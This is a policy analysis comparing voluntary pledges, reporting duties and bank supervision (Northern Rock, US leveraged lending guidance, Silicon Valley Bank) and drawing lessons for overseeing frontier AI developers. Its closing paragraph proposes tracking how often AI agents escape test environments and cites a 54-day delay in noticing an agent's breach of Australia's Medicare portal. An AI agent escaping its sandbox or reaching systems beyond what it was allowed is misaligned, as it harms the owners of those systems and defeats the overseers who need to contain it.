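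Automatic emergency braking in the United States is a good example of a voluntary stage that worked. In March 2016, 20 companies that sold almost all the country's new cars promised NHTSA and an insurers' research body that they would make it standard on nearly all of them by September 2022. By late 2023 all 20 had fitted it to at least 95% of the vehicles the pledge covered, though some were about a year late.

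This pledge was easier to keep than most AI commitments. It had a single measurable target, and NHTSA published each company's progress every year. Fitting the brakes also helped a car's safety rating and gave the company something to advertise. Carmakers knew that NHTSA could write a binding rule if the pledge failed. The pledge was enough to get the brakes into cars, but the agency still wrote a rule in 2024 because it wanted them to work at higher speeds and detect pedestrians in the dark.

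Connected devices for businesses may be another success. Panesar and colleagues found that 44 of 48 manufacturers of such devices (92%) had a vulnerability disclosure policy, more than twice the share among consumer brands, although the British duties cover only consumer products. They did not study why, but one possible reason is that large business customers often have security staff who ask about these policies before buying, while consumers probably don't ask. The 48 companies were hand-picked, so they may not be typical.

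### Do duties to report work where requests fail?

| Technology | Under the expectation | Under the duty | Other possible reasons for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected devices | 27.1% of manufacturers had a disclosure policy in 2022 | 40.5% in 2025 | An existing upward trend, laws elsewhere, a changing sample |
| Nanomaterials | 11 British submissions in about two years; 29 American participants in the first year | 3,409 French declarations in the first year | Repeat declarations of one material, a later start |
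| Automated vehicles | 16 safety self-assessments in about two years | 522 crash reports in about ten months | A different kind of information, more vehicles |
| Online safety in Australia | Platforms could ignore the expectations, but had to answer questions about them | Parliament passed a duty of care in November 2026 | Too early to compare |

If the aim is only to find out what companies are doing, duties to report seem to work where requests fail. The French register is the clearest example, because the gap is too large for differences in counting to explain. Australia also supports this, since platforms disclosed embarrassing facts when the regulator could penalise silence. The evidence from automated vehicles is weaker because NHTSA never asked companies to volunteer the same crash data.

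This is probably because a company that reports voluntarily takes a risk its rivals can avoid. If only one carmaker published its crashes, its cars would look the most dangerous. When every company has to report, an honest company loses much less by reporting. The same applies to AI developers, since one that publishes its agents' misbehaviour can look worse than rivals that don't.

There is much less evidence that these duties made anyone safer. The share of device makers with a disclosure policy in 2025 was close to the earlier trend, and such a policy doesn't fix a flaw by itself. The number of crash reports doesn't show how reporting affected road deaths. Companies also sent the French government unusable data, left facts out of crash reports and refused to answer questions, even when the law required them to cooperate. A government that wants more than reports has to check them and have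 the power to act on what it finds.

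## What does bank supervision show about expectations and principles?

Bank supervisors can change what banks do by stating expectations, and they can enforce a broad principle without writing a rule for every case. But both methods depend on officials who look closely at each bank and act on what they find. Northern Rock in Britain and Silicon Valley Bank in the United States collapsed under supervisors who had strong legal powers but used them too little.

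Banking has the fullest record of these methods because its supervisors watch firms continuously. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explains that examiners of large American banks review particular functions or lines of business throughout the year, discuss them with managers, and report their findings at the end of each cycle. Between examinations, they monitor the bank's finances remotely. Supervisors also publish guidance for all banks on what they consider sound practice.

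Bank supervisors can use every level of the enforcement pyramid. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, calls an ordinary finding a "matter requiring attention" and an urgent one a "matter requiring immediate attention". Neither carries a penalty by itself, but a bank that doesn't act on one may get a lower rating, which can prevent it from buying other businesses. Supervisors can then seek a written agreement, issue a formal order or impose a fine, and the authorities can ultimately close the bank.

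### Northern Rock and the Financial Services Authority

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), Britain's main financial regulator until 2013, described itself as principles-based. Its 11 Principles for Businesses included duties to act with integrity and to treat customers fairly. The principles were binding, and the FSA could punish a firm for breaching one even if the firm had broken no detailed rule.

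Julia Black's *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (2010) sets out the FSA's reasons for this approach. Detailed rules had not stopped firms from selling people unsuitable products, and had worked badly when markets changed. Senior managers could understand a principle more easily than a mass of requirements, and were less likely to follow the letter of the rules while missing their purpose. The FSA still had several thousand pages of detailed rules, so its regime was never as simple as the label "principles-based" suggested.

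Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, relied heavily on borrowing from financial markets. When those markets froze in the summer of 2007, it could not replace its funding and had to ask the Bank of England for emergency support. Customers queued outside its branches to withdraw their savings, and the government nationalised the bank in February 2008.

Eighteen months before Northern Rock's rescue, an FSA panel decided that the bank merited the lightest supervisory regime and extended the gap between its major risk reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*. The bank was still supposed to receive "close and continuous" monitoring. Black writes that this monitoring was remote and ad hoc, and that the rest of the FSA assumed there was much more of it.

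*FSA Weak Report on Northern Rock* (2008) lists four failings that the FSA's internal auditors identified. The supervisors did not press Northern Rock's managers about the weakness of its business model as markets changed. The supervisors' own managers did not properly check their work. Too few people supervised the bank, and the FSA made too little use of the information it had about risks. *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms* adds that officials failed to record key meetings.

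None of these failings concerns the wording of the rules. The FSA's board considered the audit and reaffirmed its support for principles-based regulation, Mondo Visione reported. However, an organisation reviewing its own mistakes has some reason to blame poor execution rather than a philosophy it has promoted for years. *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse* (Langton, 2008) reports that the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, accepted that the supervision had fallen below an acceptable standard but said it was "impossible to judge" whether better supervision would have changed the outcome.

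### Principles on paper and in practice

Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics, distinguishes the form of a rulebook from how officials use it. A regime is principles-based in form if principles dominate its rulebook. It is principles-based in substance if officials keep discussing with firms what the requirements mean, judge firms by results, and examine whether firms' internal controls work. Securities regulators in British Columbia, for example, could not introduce principles but adopted much of this approach while enforcing detailed rules.

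The FSA checked whether large banks had suitable committees, procedures and reporting lines, but mostly left their business strategy alone. Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in 2008, told MPs that this approach reflected a belief that markets corrected themselves and that managers were best placed to judge their own risks. Politicians also pressed the FSA to be less intrusive, partly because London was competing with New York for financial business. British ministers who worry that a law will drive AI developers away face similar pressure.

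The FSA supervised the sale of financial products to consumers much more closely. Its Treating Customers Fairly programme, based on a single principle, set six outcomes that firms had to achieve. Firms had to produce evidence that they were treating customers fairly at every stage, from designing a product to dealing with customers after the sale. They also had to send "mystery shoppers" to test their own sales staff. Some firms offered customer satisfaction surveys as evidence. The FSA replied that people could be satisfied with an unsuitable product because they had no way to judge it.

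The same regulator therefore applied the same principles at two very different intensities. This supports Black's view that the light supervision of large banks did not result from using principles. But it doesn't show that the closer supervision worked. Firms later paid more than £38bn in compensation over payment protection insurance, which was supposed to cover loan repayments if a borrower fell ill or lost a job. They sold some of those policies while the FSA was regulating insurance sales.

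After the financial crisis, the FSA kept its 11 principles but changed how it supervised firms. It increased its supervisory staff by 30%. Sants said that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles". Between October 2008 and January 2010, the FSA interviewed 332 candidates for influential positions at financial firms and rejected 25.

Black concludes that the FSA's problem was arguably that it was not principles-based enough. This is persuasive about Northern Rock, where officials neglected the judgement and follow-up that principles require. But the same argument could excuse any failure, since a defender of principles-based regulation can always say that officials did not apply it properly. If an approach works only when officials are unusually skilled and politicians leave them alone, that is a weakness of the approach. Black also notes that detailed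 rules did not do particularly well in the crisis, so replacing the principles with more rules would not have been an obvious solution.

Tougher enforcement can also undermine a principle. A firm may misread a word like "fairly" in good faith. If officials punish every small mistake, firms will ask for detailed rules to protect themselves, and the principle will gradually turn into a rulebook. Officials therefore need to distinguish honest misreadings from attempts to exploit vague wording. This requires the kind of shared understanding that Braithwaite's case for principles also depends on.

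### The Consumer Duty

The FSA's successor for consumer protection, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), has since added a broader principle, the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". It took effect on 31 July 2023 for products still on sale, and a year later for those no longer sold. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. The FCA has also set more detailed requirements and guidance on product design, value for money, communication and customer support.

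The FCA made the duty under powers that Parliament had already given it, so it did not need a new Act. It can fine a firm that breaches the duty or take other formal action, but customers can't sue over a breach of the duty itself.

An early example concerned GAP insurance, which covers the difference between what a driver paid for a car and what an ordinary insurer pays out if the car is written off. The FCA found that only 6% of premiums went on claims, while some firms paid up to 70% in commission to sellers. In February 2024, insurers with about 80% of the market agreed to pause sales. Some resumed sales a few months later after changing their products.

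No rule specified the minimum share of premiums that an insurer had to pay out. The FCA could object to an obviously poor result without first writing such a rule, and firms knew that it could take formal action if they refused. But the Consumer Duty was not solely responsible, because the FCA already had rules requiring insurance to offer fair value.

The duty's effect across the whole industry is harder to measure. It applied to thousands of firms at once, which leaves no obvious comparison group, and interest rates and living costs were changing at the same time. The GAP case shows how officials can use a binding principle when they have good data, but not how often firms improve products that nobody has investigated.

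### When American banks followed guidance

The best evidence on expectations comes from leveraged lending, which means lending to companies that already have a lot of debt, often to finance a takeover. On 21 March 2013 the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance on managing the risks. They warned that total debt above six times a company's annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation raised concerns in most industries. For a company earning $50m a year, that meant debt of more than $300m. The guidance did not make such loans illegal.

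Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, examined how lending changed after the original guidance and again after regulators clarified it. They separated the large banks under the closest supervision from other banks and from nonbank lenders such as investment funds. They found that the guidance mainly affected the most closely supervised large banks, and only after the clarifications. Regulators published these as answers to frequently asked questions on 7 November 2014, almost 20 months after the original guidance.

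This suggests that banks responded once they understood what examiners would object to, and that they responded most where examiners were likely to notice. But the clarifications may not be the only cause. The regulators published them on the same day as a review that criticised banks' leveraged lending, so banks could have been reacting to signs that officials had lost patience. The timing alone doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

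The regulators were less successful at reducing the risk to the financial system as a whole. Kim and colleagues found that leveraged lending moved to nonbanks. These lenders did not seem to use laxer standards than the banks, but they borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund the extra loans. Some of the risk may therefore have returned to the banks indirectly.

In a hypothetical example, a bank would have lent $100m to a heavily indebted company. After the guidance, an investment fund makes the loan instead, using $40m of its investors' money and $60m borrowed from the bank. If the company repays only $70m, the fund can still repay the bank in full, whereas the bank would have lost $30m on a direct loan. If the company repays only $40m, the bank loses $20m instead of $60m. The bank loses less in both cases, but it is still exposed to the company, and its supervisors no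 longer directly oversee the lender that decided to make the loan.

The same could happen with AI. If officials persuade a few well-known developers to withhold a hazardous capability, customers may turn to a less careful developer or download an open-weight model. Training a frontier model is much harder than making a loan, so the shift might be slower. Officials would still need to watch developers that had not agreed to cooperate.

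### How the guidance lost its authority

The lending guidance also raised the question of when an expectation becomes a rule in practice. Senator Pat Toomey asked GAO whether the guidance was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit rules to Congress and lets Congress overturn them. The regulators had not submitted the guidance, but GAO concluded in October 2017 that it was a rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *GAO Issues Opinions on Applicability of Congressional Review Act to Two Guidance*.

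In 2018 the regulators confirmed that supervisory guidance does not have the force of law, and in 2021 the Federal Reserve put that position into a regulation. But according to Mayer Brown (2025), members of the House Financial Services Committee complained in November 2025 that examiners had continued to enforce the lending guidance. If the members were right, a bank could have been legally free to make a loan while knowing that its examiner would count the loan against it.

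The OCC and the FDIC withdrew the interagency leveraged lending guidance on 5 December 2025. In the OCC's *Leveraged Lending* (2025), they told banks to follow "general principles for safe and sound lending" instead, and they replaced the guidance with eight broader considerations. According to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC rescind old guidance and provide eight lending points* (2025), the agencies called the old guidance overly restrictive and said it had contributed to banks losing market share to lenders outside regulatory oversight. The Federal Reserve had not withdrawn its support for the guidance when White & Case's *Comptroller of the Currency and FDIC withdraw from Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance* appeared.

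The regulators' explanation fits the findings of Kim and colleagues, but investors also had other reasons to put money into private lending, such as higher returns. Banking Dive reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, saw the growth of private lending as a sign that regulators had overburdened banks. But Martin Gruenberg, a former FDIC chairman, noted that some nonbank lenders have a lot of debt and deep connections to the banking system. His concern could equally support closer oversight of nonbanks.

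Wu argued that one advantage of informal pressure is that officials can easily withdraw it if they prove wrong. Bank regulators did withdraw this guidance without a new law, but it took them more than 12 years. A regulation written after public consultation would have given banks a clearer chance to object at the start, but it would also have been harder to abandon when the government's priorities changed.

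### Thirty-one open findings at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had about $212bn in assets when it failed on 10 March 2023. It served mostly technology and life sciences companies and had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. Deposit insurance did not cover most of its deposits. The bank had invested much of the money in long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose.

On 8 March the bank announced a $1.8bn loss on securities it had sold. The next day customers withdrew more than $40bn, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100bn more the day after. Together, the actual and expected withdrawals came to roughly 85% of the bank's deposits.

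The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of its own supervision found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Officials had recognised many of the bank's weaknesses but were slow to move from describing them to forcing a change:

| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity, the bank's ability to meet withdrawals, but kept its liquidity rating satisfactory |
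| May 2022 | Issued three urgent findings on the board, internal audit and risk management |
| August 2022 | Downgraded the bank for the first time since at least 2017 |
| November 2022 | Issued a finding on how the bank modelled interest rate risk, after raising weaknesses less formally in earlier examinations |
| March 2023 | Had spent more than seven months preparing an informal agreement on the bank's problems, which they had not delivered when it failed |

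The bank's earlier good ratings made its supervisors hesitate. They had rated it satisfactory in mid-2021, when they were still treating it as a smaller bank. A few months later, some questioned whether they could reasonably change the rating so soon. They also wanted to gather more evidence and reach a consensus with officials in Washington.

In 2018 the Federal Reserve also raised the asset threshold for its stricter supervision programme from $50bn to $100bn, which delayed that supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and meet a higher standard of proof. In 2021 staff told the bank to expect an agreement on its information technology, then dropped the matter because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

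This part of the review needs some caution because Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, led the review, and it partly blames his predecessor's policies. It also acknowledges that the effect of those policies is difficult to judge. But GAO (2023) likewise found that regulators had not escalated their actions in time.

Making the findings legally binding might not have solved the problem. The bank repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive a loss of funding, and the Federal Reserve's reviewers concluded that the resulting shortfall violated a binding regulation. Supervisors could have issued an urgent finding requiring immediate action, but they accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as "operational".

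Another criticism is that supervisors were active but focused on the wrong things. A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that examination had come to resemble management consulting, and that supervisors needed to use their existing powers on the core financial risks rather than simply get tougher. The Federal Reserve's list of the 31 findings gives this some support. Thirteen concerned information technology, data or cybersecurity, and the bank could have fixed all of these and still failed in the same way. Six concerned liquidity, and only one specifically concerned interest rate risk.

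Both criticisms can be right. The supervisors had identified serious liquidity problems by November 2021, so better priorities alone would not have been enough. But a long list of findings can make it harder for a bank's directors to see which problem might destroy the bank. A regulator that sent an AI developer 31 requests would need to make clear which ones the developer had to meet before its next release.

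The people running the bank still bear the main responsibility. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that managers had emphasised growth and failed to put adequate controls in place. In April 2022, after breaching an internal limit on interest rate risk, the bank changed the assumptions in its model instead of reducing the risk. An AI developer can do something similar by rewriting a safety threshold that its newest model has crossed.

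### What bank supervisors have that AI officials may lack

A bank needs permission to operate, and the authorities can take it away. They rarely have to, because they can usually impose smaller sanctions first, such as a lower rating. Britain and the United States do not license frontier AI developers in this way. The European Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, but it has much less experience of using its powers than bank supervisors do.

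Bank examiners also have a legal right to inspect a bank's records. The AI Security Institute has no such right over AI developers, and the Commission gained one only in August 2026. The Northern Rock case shows that such a right does little good unless officials use it often enough to notice when a company's position has changed.

This requires a lot of staff. The Federal Reserve assigned about 20 people to Silicon Valley Bank after moving it into the stricter programme in 2021, up from about eight. When enforcement began, the EU's AI evaluation unit had 36 people for all the developers it covered. Staff also need relevant experience. Before Silicon Valley Bank changed programmes, its examiners came mostly from groups that supervised smaller banks, and some may have known less about managing a bank of that size. AI officials could have the same difficulty whenever a new model can do something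 earlier models couldn't.

Supervisors and banks also share measures of risk, such as how much capital a bank has to absorb losses and how many of its assets it could quickly turn into cash. The Federal Reserve calculated that Silicon Valley Bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets required in December 2022 if the stricter rules from before 2019 had still applied. An examiner can act on such a figure without first winning an argument about the bank's whole strategy.

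But agreed measures can mislead. One common ratio counted Silicon Valley Bank's deposits as a fairly stable source of money, although they came in large, uninsured amounts from closely connected customers who could all leave together. Supervisors need to understand why a measure usually works so they can tell when it doesn't work for a particular company.

Frontier AI has no equivalent of a capital ratio, because developers largely set their own tests and thresholds. Officials could start with simpler measures that every developer calculates in the same way, such as how often its agents escape a test environment and how long the developer takes to notice. On the second measure, OpenAI's figure for the breach of Australia's Medicare portal would have been 54 days.
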